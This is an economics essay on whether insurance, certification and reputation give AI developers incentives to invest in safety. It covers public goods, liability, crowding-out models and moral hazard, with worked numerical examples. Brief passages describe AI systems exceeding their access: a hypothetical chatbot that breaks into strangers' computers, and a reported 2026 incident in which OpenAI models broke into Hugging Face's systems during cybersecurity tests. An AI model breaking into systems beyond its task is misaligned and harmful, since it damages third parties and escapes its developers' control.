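# Insurance, Certification and Reputation as Incentives for AI Safety

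## Which parts of AI safety are collective, and which benefits are private

Insurance, certification and reputation can all reward a company for taking care. An insurer can charge it less, an auditor can certify it, and customers who trust it can bring it more business. Some legal scholars and economists hope that these rewards could lead companies to improve AI safety (the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems) without a regulator having to specify how. Much depends on who benefits from safety, because a company has much less reason to pay for benefits that go to others than for those it keeps.

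Suppose a company sells travel agencies a chatbot that occasionally gives travellers bad legal advice about cancelling bookings. Travellers complain and the agencies start looking at a rival's chatbot, so the company fixes the fault and recovers the cost from the fees the agencies keep paying. Its engineers also suspect that the model will, very rarely and under unknown conditions, break into a stranger's computer system. Finding out when this happens would take a team of researchers a couple of years. The company has little commercial reason to fund that research, because no travel agency has asked for it, the people at risk aren't customers, and every competitor could copy a method that works.

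The company's incentives are flawed in two ways. First, strangers bear the risk. A *risk externality* is the expected harm that a firm's activity imposes on people who are neither its owners nor its customers, and a firm that ignores this harm will take too little care. Second, the research helps competitors as much as it helps the company. It produces a *public good*, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and which nobody can stop others from using. Making the company pay strangers for the harm it does them would correct the externality, but would give it no reason to work for its competitors' benefit.

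Club goods fall between public and private goods. All members of a group can enjoy them without using them up, while outsiders get nothing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, gives satellite networks and academic journals as examples.

### Four parts of AI safety

AI safety can be divided by who benefits into product reliability, the protection of third parties, the industry's shared reputation, and safety knowledge. The same engineering work can serve several of these.

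Product reliability is the part of AI safety with the most private benefit, because products that work bring in sales. A *private benefit* of safety is a reward that the firm keeps, such as sales or protection from lawsuits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the usual economic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If buyers know how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, so the seller has good reason to find the faults before they do. But buyers can't inspect a complex machine learning model any more than they can inspect aviation software, so they can't reward the seller for safety they don't know about.

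Even the benefits of everyday reliability are not wholly private when other businesses use the model to serve travellers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the source of the travel agency example above, analyses one provider whose language model serves several competing businesses. Each business can train the model further on its own data, which helps only that business, while the provider can make the underlying model safer, which helps all of them. The paper finds that the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains over its fee with each business and receives only part of the value of its safety work. These results are theoretical and cover ordinary errors, not catastrophes.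 The paper counts only accidents that hurt the businesses through lost reputation or penalties.

When a product harms third parties, the losses may not fall on anyone in its supply chain. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car, but brakes that protect the driver also protect pedestrians. With AI, the interests of customers and third parties can conflict. A system that generates a fake sexual image of a real person gives the customer what they wanted and harms the person depicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses such imagery as its example of a market failure. More attention to what customers want would make that problem worse.

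Developers also share a reputation. If one of them caused a disaster, people would probably think worse of them all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts this as a collective action problem because the whole industry would gain from more care, but each company would prefer the others to provide it. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial stake in insurance for AI.) The industry's reputation is a public good among developers, since one developer can benefit from it without leaving less for the others, and careful developers can't exclude careless ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a document by AI scientists from several countries, points to another common interest in research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely.

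The remaining part of AI safety is safety knowledge, meaning methods for testing AI models, controlling them and understanding why they behave as they do. Of all the parts, it is the closest to a pure public good and the hardest to address through law.

### Why liability doesn't pay for research

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that liability law handles externalities well but public goods badly. This concession carries some weight because Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance. In Weil's account, developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable AI, while third parties, who had no say, bear most of the risk. Liability corrects for this by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But an advance in safety research is an idea that any number of developers can use at once, and it is hard to use without revealing it to others.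 Markets undersupply goods like that, regardless of how courts handle accidents.

Suppose ten developers face perfect liability, so that each pays in full for any harm it does. A research project would cost $50 million and cut each developer's expected damages by $10 million. The project is worth doing because it would save them $100 million in total. But a developer that funded it alone would spend $50 million to save $10 million, so the research doesn't happen, even though liability gives each developer the right incentive to prevent accidents.

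They could split the cost, though each would rather leave it to the other nine. Alternatively, a single insurer covering all ten would be willing to spend 50 to save 100, because it would be paying the damages. Trout lists safety research among the things insurers sometimes fund. Weil's claim is about liability acting alone, and Weil proposes prizes, public subsidies and private philanthropy as remedies.

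Liability also misses some externalities. Weil doubts that anyone could win a lawsuit over AI-generated misinformation in an election. If a leading developer published details of its model, lagging competitors could catch up, and the leaders could rush in response and eventually cause an injury. No court could sensibly trace that injury back to the publication. A firm that couldn't pay the full damages also has too little reason to prevent the harm.

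Bengio and colleagues write that companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in research and other ways of reducing harm, particularly when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company which does invest heavily may fall behind faster competitors. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that companies and countries will be tempted to wait for others to act, because the benefits of safety are public while its costs fall on whoever pays for it. Both groups infer a shortfall from how the incentives are arranged, and neither estimates its size. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that companies may do less safety research if everyone expects them to give their advances away, and that calling safety a global responsibility can take pressure off the few developers able to improve it.

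### How separate efforts add up

How much damage free riding does depends on how the parties' efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004), which builds on a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, analyzes three cases with computer systems in mind and illustrates them with a city defended by walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that went into it, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point, only the weakest link matters. If the city has several walls, one behind another, protection depends on the highest wall, which represents the best single effort.

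In Varian's model, each party gains *v* if the system works and bears a cost of *c* for each unit of effort *x*. The chance that the system works is *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum, minimum or maximum of all the parties' efforts. Each party chooses *x* to maximize *P*(*F*)·*v* − *c*·*x*, so it stops when another unit of effort would cost more than it adds to that party's own expected gain, ignoring any benefit to the others.

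Suppose ten identical developers would each lose 10 in a disaster, and strangers would lose 900 in total. Each unit of effort costs 1, and the chance of disaster falls exponentially with the developers' combined effort *F*, as *e* to the power −*F*. The table shows the chance of disaster that remains when the developers put in as much effort as the losses in the left-hand column justify.

| Losses that count | Sum, or best effort | Weakest link |
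|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own (10) | 10% | 10% at best |
| All ten developers' (100) | 1% | 10% |
| Developers' and strangers' (1,000) | 0.1% | 1% |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern comes from the model. When safety depends on the sum of developers' efforts, or only on the best effort, developers who act separately leave the risk ten times higher than they would choose together. Varian shows that when developers differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort and the others free-ride.

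When safety depends on the weakest link, by contrast, extra effort by one developer achieves nothing unless the other nine match it. No developer can free ride, and ten identical developers can reach on their own the level they would have agreed on. But they can also all end up doing nothing, since that is each developer's best reply if it expects the others to do nothing. This is the reason for the "at best" in the table. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below it, so that each party knows what to expect of the others. A widely used safety certificate might conceivably do the same. When the developers differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all.

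Blomquist and colleagues match the three patterns to AI. They class breakthroughs such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) as best effort, because one success could serve everyone. Shared standards for assessing safety resemble a sum because they need contributions from many parties. Basic safety practice among those who build or deploy AI is a weakest-link problem, since careless development in one place can endanger people everywhere. This seems broadly right: research mostly follows the best-effort or sum pattern, and accident prevention the weakest link. The fit is looser for accidents, though, because a careful developer still prevents its own accidents when others are careless, whereas in the pure weakest-link model its extra care would be wasted. The model fits better where a single failure is enough to harm everyone, as with a very large catastrophe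 or damage to the industry's reputation.

### Racing, and what cooperation could fix

Competition over speed makes safety harder to maintain, a problem Askell and colleagues described early on, in 2019. If several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish earns the most, one may cut its testing to move faster. Its rivals then expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. The companies finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products, even though they would all have preferred that everyone stay careful.

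Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on a real advantage in coming first, and that in many industries latecomers do better. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed as well, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They answer that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive enough in that industry to keep safety standards from collapsing.

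Cooperation among developers could move them from the top row of the table to the middle one, but not to the bottom row. An agreement among companies that each look after their own profits still leaves out the strangers' 900. Liability, regulation or the consciences of the people who work there would have to make the companies take it into account.

More research wouldn't end the race by itself either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that risk a disaster whenever AI capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. The disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk grows in proportion to how far capabilities are ahead, the firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

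### Cover, certificates and reputation

The private rewards come from different people, who judge a developer on different things. Insurers care about claims, so they will press a developer to protect strangers as far as the law makes the developer liable to them, but they have no direct reason to go further. Auditors and standards bodies grant certificates, and verifiers with a government licence might too. A certificate covers only what the auditor checked, and it is worth having if buyers ask for it or the law gives something in return. Customers, employees, investors and officials form a developer's reputation from what they hear, so harm that nobody notices or traces to its source doesn't damage it.

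Insurance, certification and a good reputation do not reward developers for producing research that anyone can use. A developer may still produce some while seeking them, because the same spending can bring both private and public benefits.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer discovers a technique that makes its models much safer and keeps it secret. Competitors could use the technique without depriving the developer of it, but they don't have access to it, so it isn't a public good while it stays secret. Secrecy gives the developer something to sell and more reason to do such research, but people exposed to competitors' models are no safer than before. Competitors may also spend money rediscovering the technique. Weil doubts that such secrets last, and Blomquist and colleagues also expect intellectual property protection to limit the spread of safety knowledge only temporarily.

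Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers to use, has argued that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His view is unsurprising, since his business is built on openness. A reasonable counterargument is that methods for understanding a model can also help people build a more powerful one, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, so publishing a safety technique may also help competitors make their models more capable.

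Delangue was speaking after a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, which involved the other hard case, a model used only inside the company that built it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in while attempting cybersecurity tests, and that the main driver was an internal research model. OpenAI deactivated that model after the incident and described it as a prototype it had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

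A model like that has no outside buyers, so no customer could have complained about it or switched to a competitor's, and OpenAI would have had no customer to show a certificate to. The harm fell on another company, which makes it a clear externality. Trout argues in general terms that market forces discipline firms much better for accidents involving their products than for other accidents, and here the only outside pressures left were possible damages and bad publicity. Internal models are a significant exception, because leading AI companies have more capable systems in-house than the ones they offer to the public, as Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026.

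## When one purchase yields both private and public safety benefits

An AI company might pay for a safety audit only to get a certificate that helps it sell to banks and hospitals. To pass, it still has to fix faults that could have hurt strangers, who get this protection without paying for it. Economists call a good that yields both a private and a public benefit, as this audit does, an *impure public good*.

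Much of the hope for insurance and certification depends on purchases of this kind, because a company that wants the private benefit must also provide the public one. But the company may already be paying for other work that benefits the public, such as publishing safety research, and may do less of it once it has a certificate. When growth in one source of safety reduces another, this is called *crowding out*. Whether it leaves the public worse off depends on what else the company could buy and what it cares about.

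### The model

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, assume that people buy goods for their characteristics. One unit of an impure public good *g* yields α units of a private characteristic *X* and β units of a public characteristic *Y*. Everyone enjoys all of *Y*, whoever paid for it, so a buyer benefits from β*g* plus whatever others supply. The buyer keeps buying *g* until its price equals α times the value to them of one more unit of *X* plus β times the value to them of one more unit of *Y*. Because the buyer doesn't count the value of *Y* to others, they usually still buy less than would be best for everyone.

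In this original version, *g* is the only source of either characteristic. *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (Kotchen, 2003) adds substitutes. One of its examples is coffee grown in the shade of a tropical forest, which provides both coffee (*X*) and habitat for migratory birds (*Y*). A coffee drinker could instead buy ordinary coffee, *c*, which supplies only *X*, or donate to a conservation charity, *d*, which supplies only *Y*.

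Neither paper is about AI, so applying the model to AI companies is only an illustration. Suppose a company buys an audited safety programme (*g*). The programme provides commercial security (*X*), meaning customers' trust and protection from lawsuits, and a reduction in harm to strangers (*Y*). The company could also get *X* from marketing and legal defence (*c*), or supply *Y* directly by publishing safety research or giving money to an independent laboratory (*d*).

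The company's payoff is the money it has left plus *F*(*X*, *Y*), the monetary value it places on the two characteristics. For a company that only pursues profit, *F* consists of extra revenue and avoided losses, so *Y* matters only to the extent that harm to strangers would cost the company money. If the people running the company also care about strangers, they value *Y* more.

### The price of the public part

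Suppose one unit of the audited programme costs $6 million and yields one unit each of *X* and *Y*, while $4 million of marketing would yield the same unit of *X*. A company that was going to spend the $4 million anyway can protect strangers for only $2 million more. In general, when *c* is available, the implicit price of *Y* is

(p_g − αp_c)/β

where p_g and p_c are the prices of *g* and *c*. To get one unit of *Y*, the company needs 1/β units of *g*, which cost p_g/β. Those units also bring α/β units of *X*, so the company can buy that much less *c* and save αp_c/β. The formula is the cost minus the saving. If each unit of the programme yielded only half a unit of *Y*, the price would be (6 − 4)/0.5, or $4 million.

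The price of *Y* also depends on α, the private benefit of the programme. If the certificate attracted a quarter more customers, raising α to 1.25, the price of *Y* would fall from $2 million to $1 million, even with no change to the audit behind the certificate. The basic case for certificates is that a stronger private reward makes it cheaper to protect strangers.

The formula applies only if p_c is below p_g/α. Otherwise *g* supplies *X* at least as cheaply as marketing (*c*) does and also provides some *Y*, so nobody would buy *c*.

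If the company buys some *c* and cannot supply *Y* directly, Kotchen shows that it supplies more *Y* when *g* gets cheaper or when α or β rises. Offering *g* cannot reduce the company's supply of *Y*, because without *g* it couldn't supply any. The effect of making *c* more expensive is less predictable. If legal defence costs more, the company saves more by switching to the audited programme, but commercial security as a whole also costs more. The company will supply more *Y* if *X* and *Y* are substitutes (having more of one makes it want less of the other), but could supply more or less if they are complements (having more of one makes it want more of the other).

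### When a cheaper audit means less safety

Now suppose the company can't get *X* from marketing or lawyers, but can contribute to *Y* directly at a price p_d. This changes which characteristic the company gets as a by-product. Each unit of *g* provides β units of *Y* that the company would otherwise have supplied through *d*, so the implicit price of *X* is (p_g − βp_d)/α. The company will contribute directly only if that is a cheaper source of *Y* than the audit.

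A numerical example shows what can go wrong. Let

*F* = 10*X* + 10*Y* − *X*²/2 − *Y*²/2 − *kXY*

with α = β = 1 and p_d = 2, and suppose nobody else supplies any *Y*. The first unit of *Y* is worth 10 to the company, each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before, and each unit of *X* lowers the value of another unit of *Y* by *k*. The characteristics are substitutes if *k* is positive and complements if it is negative. The company adds to *X* and *Y* until another unit of each is worth its price:

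10 − *X* − *kY* = p_g − 2

10 − *Y* − *kX* = 2

The audit is the only source of *X*, so *g* equals *X*, and *d* makes up the rest of *Y*. The table shows what happens when the audit's price falls from 6 to 4.5, perhaps because a government subsidises it.

| Relation between X and Y | Price of g | g bought | d contributed | Total Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 6 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 6.67 |
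| | 4.5 | 4.67 | 1.00 | 5.67 |
| Unrelated (k = 0) | 6 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| | 4.5 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 6 | 13.33 | 1.33 | 14.67 |
| | 4.5 | 15.33 | 0.33 | 15.67 |

With substitutes, the subsidy leads the company to buy much more auditing but leaves strangers less safe. The extra auditing adds 2 units of *Y*, and the company withdraws 2 units of direct contributions because the auditing has replaced them. It then withdraws a third unit because having more commercial security makes it value protecting strangers less. With *k* = 0, the company stops after withdrawing 2 units, so total *Y* doesn't change. With complements, the additional *X* makes *Y* worth more to the company, so it cuts its contributions by only 1 unit.

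The loss is also hard to reverse with a bigger subsidy. In the example with substitutes, the company stops contributing directly once the price falls to 4, when total *Y* is down to 5.33. Below that price there are no direct contributions left to crowd out, so *Y* rises, but it only gets back to 6.67 when the audit is free.

Improving the audit doesn't necessarily help either. If each unit of the programme yielded 1.25 units of *Y* instead of 1, at the original price of 6, the company would buy 3.33 units of *g* and contribute 2.17 units directly, for a total of 6.33, which is less protection than the original audit produced. Kotchen shows more generally that when the characteristics are substitutes and the buyer is contributing directly, either a lower price for *g* or a better technology for producing it reduces total *Y*.

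Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, finds that under reasonable conditions, markets for impure public goods can improve or worsen both the environment and social welfare. The working-paper version also derives conditions sufficient to rule out the bad outcomes.

The sign of *k* matters a lot for an AI company, and it could plausibly be positive or negative. Suppose a company publishes safety research partly to reassure its staff and the officials who might regulate it. A certificate that reassures the same people would make the research less valuable to the company, as with substitutes. But a company with a certificate and many cautious customers has more to lose if another developer causes a disaster and the public turns against AI, so it might want more research that makes everyone's models safer. We can't tell from the algebra which case is more realistic,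 and the answer could easily differ between companies.

### A company that wants only the private part

Some companies may place no value on *Y*. Such a company makes no voluntary contributions, so a certificate can't crowd them out. It gets *X* from whichever source is cheapest, so it buys *c* whenever p_c is below p_g/α, regardless of β.

Suppose such a company values *X* at 10*X* − *X*²/2 and can buy marketing at a price of 4. When the audited programme costs 6, the company buys 6 units of marketing and protects no one. Cutting the programme's price to 4.5 changes nothing, because marketing is still cheaper. If the price falls to 3.5, the company stops buying marketing and buys 6.5 units of *g*, which also supplies 6.5 units of *Y*, even though the company places no value on *Y*.

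The danger therefore depends on the company. A company that cares about strangers may substitute a certificate for things it was already doing for them, while one that doesn't care may find a cheaper way to look safe or defend itself in court, and never buy the certificate. A subsidy that does nothing for an indifferent company can reduce what a conscientious one supplies, as the cut from 6 to 4.5 does in the two examples.

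To attract indifferent companies, a certificate needs a large private benefit relative to its price, and customers need to be able to tell it from marketing. It is less likely to discourage conscientious companies if the private benefit is worth more to those that also make direct contributions, so that the two are complements. For instance, an auditor could grant the certificate only to companies that share what they learn about dangerous faults. The sharing would then be part of *g*, and a company couldn't stop sharing without losing the certificate.

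Many companies can choose among all three goods. Kotchen shows that they will then buy the audited programme only if it costs less than buying its benefits separately, which means that p_g must be below αp_c + βp_d. When it does, a company never buys both marketing (*c*) and donated research (*d*), since it could save money by replacing some of each with the programme. Whether the company adds marketing or research to the programme determines which of the two sets of effects applies.

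### How one contributor responds to another

So far the company has assumed that no one else contributes to safety. If a government or a rival contributes more, the company may contribute less. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, give an extreme version of this for a pure public good, where a contributor benefits only from the total amount supplied.

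Suppose two developers each have $12 million to divide between their own products and shared safety research, and each wants to maximise its product spending multiplied by the total both spend on research. Each gives $4 million to research and spends $8 million on its products. If $3 million is then moved from one developer to the other, the poorer developer cuts its contribution to $1 million and the richer one raises its contribution to $7 million. Research still gets $8 million in total, and each developer still spends $8 million on its products.

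A tax doesn't increase total research spending either. If the government taxes each developer $2 million and spends the $4 million on research, each developer cuts its own contribution from $4 million to $2 million, and the total is again $8 million. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list this complete crowding out among the paper's findings that startled economists at the time.

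Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain why in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. A contributor's preferred total depends only on its own budget plus what others give. Adding up these conditions for all contributors gives an equation that includes their combined budget but not each one's share. This neutrality result holds only for transfers small enough that every contributor keeps giving. Moving $6 million between the two developers would make the poorer one stop giving. The richer one would then give $9 million, and total research would rise.

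Faias and colleagues also describe a result that could matter to an industry with one main funder of research. If only one of three parties contributes to a public good and the other two give it $1 each, it will normally spend some of that $2 on the public good. All three gain if the extra spending is worth more than $1 to each of the two that paid. Neither would give the dollar alone, so they need an agreement.

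An impure public good weakens neutrality only in some circumstances. In Kotchen's model, a company that also buys *c* or contributes through *d* still offsets outside contributions one for one. If a public institute supplies one more unit of *Y*, a company making direct contributions supplies one unit less. A company that only buys *g* can't cut back as easily, because buying less *g* also means giving up some commercial security. If *X* and *Y* are substitutes, it offsets only part of the outside contribution.

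A company might even buy more safety when others do. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, show that a buyer can respond to others' contributions by buying more *g*, even when changes in the buyer's real income play no role. This requires strong complementarity and a purchase with a large enough private benefit. With *k* = −0.5 in the example above, and neither *c* nor *d* available, a company buys more *g* in response only if α is more than twice β.

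The 1984 paper applies the idea to NATO. When the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member, allies could spend less as others spent more. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which the paper dates to 1973, European members also had to prepare to fight a conventional war on their own soil. Conventional forces brought more private benefit than nuclear forces, and the two worked together. Cornes and Sandler therefore predicted that each ally would cut back less when others spent more, or even spend more itself. They report that a statistical test on nine allies strongly supported this prediction. The result is an encouraging precedent, but countries that fear invasion have an unusually strong private reason to pay for defence.

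### Do people care who gives?

Neutrality assumes that contributors care about the total and not about who supplied it. Andreoni (1990) argues in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* that donors also get a *warm glow* from their own giving, a private benefit that may come from sympathy, relief from guilt or social approval. These donors don't regard a government dollar as a perfect substitute for their own, so government funding only partly crowds out private giving. Andreoni finds that this account fits observed giving better than pure altruism does.

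*Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) cites an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman in which the experimenters reduced their own donation to a charity by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave. Because participants' gifts couldn't change the amount the charity received, pure altruists would have kept the money, but 57% of participants gave.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, found warm glow to be much weaker. They paired each participant with a child whose house had been badly damaged by fire. The participant could give money for the Red Cross to buy books for that child, and the experimenters were the only other donors. When the experimenters increased a small gift and took the increase out of the participant's budget, the participant's own giving fell by 97% of the increase. When they did the same with a large gift, it fell by 82%. Warm-glow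 theory predicts this decline in the percentage, but the estimated weight on warm glow was less than a twentieth of the weight on the child's benefit.

The child in this experiment was an identifiable person in need, which probably made the outcome matter more to participants than it would in an appeal from a large charity. Both experiments also involved individuals spending small sums. A company can't feel a warm glow, though its managers might. The nearest commercial equivalent is credit. A developer that publishes a useful safety method may impress customers and recruits, but it gets no such benefit if a rival or a university publishes the same method. If so, direct research is also an impure public good, and public funding would displace less of it than the neutrality result implies. How much less would depend on how much credit companies get, and the charity experiments offer little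 guidance on that.

### A laboratory test of impure goods

In the numerical example, the audit crowds out direct contributions because the company gets something it wants at a good price. Munro and Valente (2008) tested in *Green goods* whether even an impure good that is a bad deal can reduce giving.

In one experiment, 66 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, each divided ten tokens between themselves and a hardship fund for fellow students. Each token was worth 50p if kept and £1 if donated. The students gave £2.42 on average. In another decision, they could also choose a fixed package that paid the student £4.25 and the fund 50p. Keeping nine tokens and donating one would yield more for both, £4.50 for the student and £1 for the fund, so a rational student would ignore the package and give the same as before.

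The average donation fell to £1.67 when the package was available, with 28 of the 66 students giving less and 14 giving more. Only nine chose the package, but even among the 57 who turned it down, the average fell from £2.29 to £1.85. When Munro and Valente made each donated token worth £2 to the fund, offering a similar package reduced the average donation from £5.30 to £2.77. The drop was smaller and statistically weaker with a package that wasted no tokens and paid the student £4 and the fund £2.

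A second experiment, with 33 students, offered a package that favoured the fund, paying £2 to the student and £11 to the fund. The average donation rose from £4.90 to £5.54, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Munro and Valente take the contrast with the first experiment as evidence that the students weren't just copying whatever split they saw. They think a mostly selfish option that includes a little charity gives people an excuse to be less generous. That seems plausible, but the second experiment had half as many participants as the first and donations varied widely, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

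Busko and McMahon (2017), in *Green Markets*, report a similar result from another laboratory experiment. Impure goods that should have made no difference lowered total contributions to the public good, but better technology and larger subsidies for impure goods raised contributions. The harmful price effect that Kotchen's theory allows for didn't appear in their experiment.

If companies behaved like the students in Munro and Valente's experiment, a certificate that required very little would do the most harm, because it could let managers feel they had done their share. A demanding audit would be less likely to have this effect. But the students were dividing a few pounds and had no shareholders, competitors or board to consider. Evidence from workplaces is needed to show whether rewards more generally weaken people's motives or divert effort from safety work that nobody measures.

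### Where companies don't fit the model

A certificate may be worth more to a company whose rivals don't have one, whereas shade-grown coffee tastes the same however many other people drink it. If the certificate helps a developer win a contract because a competitor failed the audit, its private benefit, α, falls when the competitor passes. Direct contributions to safety, *d*, can also help competitors, since publishing a safety method may cut a rival's costs as well as protect the public. The price of *d* then includes any business the company loses as a result.

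van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, come closer to the situation of companies. In their model, the good reputation that firms get from joining a voluntary environmental programme is a club good, and the programme also produces a public benefit. The model contains a tension between two problems: a club can become congested as members join, while firms have a reason to free-ride on the environmental benefit that others produce. An AI certificate could face the same tension. A small group of certified developers would protect few people, but if everyone qualified, the certificate would no longer distinguish any of them.

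The model also fits poorly with the small number of leading AI developers, because it has each contributor treat everyone else's contribution as fixed. Cornes and Sandler acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify literally for two parties and easier to accept for a large group. One large AI developer might hold back its research so that a rival has to pay for it, or might fund some publicly in the hope that the rival will follow. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, an article on the website of the Canadian research centre CIRANO, shows that neutrality also fails when contributors take into account how their contributions affect prices. A few very large buyers of computer chips and technical labour could plausibly affect those prices.

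An AI company creates the risk that its safety programme reduces, whereas a coffee drinker who donates to a forest charity usually didn't cut the forest down. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) studies the related case of people who buy carbon offsets partly to make up for their own emissions. For an AI company, the private benefit can also add to the harm, because a certificate that attracts customers leads to wider use of the company's models. Suppose each unit of the audited programme prevents one unit of expected harm to strangers, but the sales it brings in cause 1.2 units. Each unit the company buys then leaves strangers worse off by 0.2 units. The ordinary model leaves this out because *g* can only add to *Y*.

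The model also treats α and β as fixed and known. Kotchen suggests that β could represent buyers' awareness of the public benefit, so buyers who know nothing about it would treat an environmentally friendly product like any other. The assumption is harder to defend for AI, because the company may be able to influence what an audit covers. It could drop expensive tests that customers don't understand, making *g* cheaper without reducing its commercial value but gradually turning it into *c*.

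Charity Christmas cards present the same difficulty. Munro and Valente point out that they often cost more than similar ordinary cards, and that the charity may receive less than the difference in price. A buyer could then do better by choosing the cheaper card and donating the savings, but would have to know how much the charity gets. The seller could solve this by printing the amount on the box. With a chatbot, it is harder for an auditor to estimate how often it would break into a stranger's computer than to count how often it gives travellers bad advice, so β is most uncertain for the harms that companies have the least commercial reason to prevent.

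## How insurance changes a firm's incentive to take care

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to find out how often a chatbot might break into a stranger's computer, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the damages it will have to pay. It can charge the developer more to cover a dangerous product, or refuse to cover it until the developer fixes the fault. But because the insurer pays for the developer's accidents, the developer has less reason to prevent them, an effect called *moral hazard*.

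Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, attribute the carelessness of insured buyers to gaps in the contract. If an insurer could specify every precaution a buyer must take in every situation, the buyer couldn't become careless. But a car insurer can't write down how closely a driver must watch the road, so it has to give the driver a financial reason to be careful instead.

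### From legal duty to claim

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders stock for warehouses, and the law makes the company pay for any damage the agent does to other people's computers. The company doesn't know how much it will owe, so it applies for liability insurance, which pays the damages a policyholder legally owes to others.

The insurer asks how the company tests the agent and who uses it, then estimates the average annual cost of claims. The premium is this estimate plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer also attaches conditions. It might require the company to test each new version before release, refuse to cover some kinds of accident, set a maximum payout (the *limit*) and leave the company to pay the first part of any loss (the *deductible*). During the year it may inspect the company's records or test the agent itself.

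If the agent wrecks a stranger's computers, the stranger demands compensation from the company. The insurer investigates, usually provides lawyers for the company, and settles or contests the claim. The insurer may refuse to pay if the company lied on its application or broke the policy's conditions.

After an accident, the insurer will probably raise the company's premium at renewal. Parra and Winter show that this threat encourages care only if insurers are unsure how dangerous the company is. If they already knew, they would learn nothing new from an accident and the premium wouldn't change. Insurers know little about most AI companies, so the threat could be strong for frequent accidents. It is much weaker for a once-in-a-century disaster, since a company could be careless for decades without having one.

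Insurers protect strangers only as far as the law makes their policyholders liable. In an example from a Cato Institute article by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, insurance that covers only a driver's own injuries encourages people to buy large, heavy vehicles, which protect the driver but do more harm to whoever they hit. A liability insurer has to pay for that harm, so it charges drivers for it.

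### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss to strangers, for which it would be fully liable. Spending $150 million a year on safety would halve that chance. This would reduce expected harm by 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million a year, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 billion it has. Without insurance, halving the chance is worth only 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year, to the firm, so it doesn't spend the money.

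Insurance could make this better or worse. The table assumes that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

| Insurance | What the firm gains each year by halving the risk | Does it spend $150m? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | No |
| Full cover, premium tracks care | $250m | Yes |
| Full cover, premium depends only on revenue | $0 | No |
| $2bn policy on top of the firm's assets, premium tracks care | $60m | No |

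Full cover costs $500 million a year, or $250 million if the insurer can see that the firm has halved the risk. The firm will therefore spend $150 million on halving the risk to save $250 million in premiums. If the insurer sets the premium by revenue alone, safety spending doesn't lower it, and the firm's own $10 billion is no longer at stake. The firm then wouldn't spend even $40 million to halve the risk, though it would have without insurance.

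The $2 billion policy does little to change the firm's incentive to take care, because the firm still loses everything if the disaster happens, and halving the chance of the disaster lowers its premium by only $10 million.

Real insurers can usually measure care, but not perfectly. This firm could pay only a fifth of the loss itself, so full cover strengthens its motive to take care if the insurer passes on more than a fifth of the $250 million saving through a lower premium. The firm would spend the $150 million only if the insurer passed on at least three-fifths. A firm that could pay the whole loss would need its premium to fall by the whole saving just to stay as careful as before. An insurer that can't measure the saving could instead make cover conditional on the spending, but this works only if the firm needs the cover.

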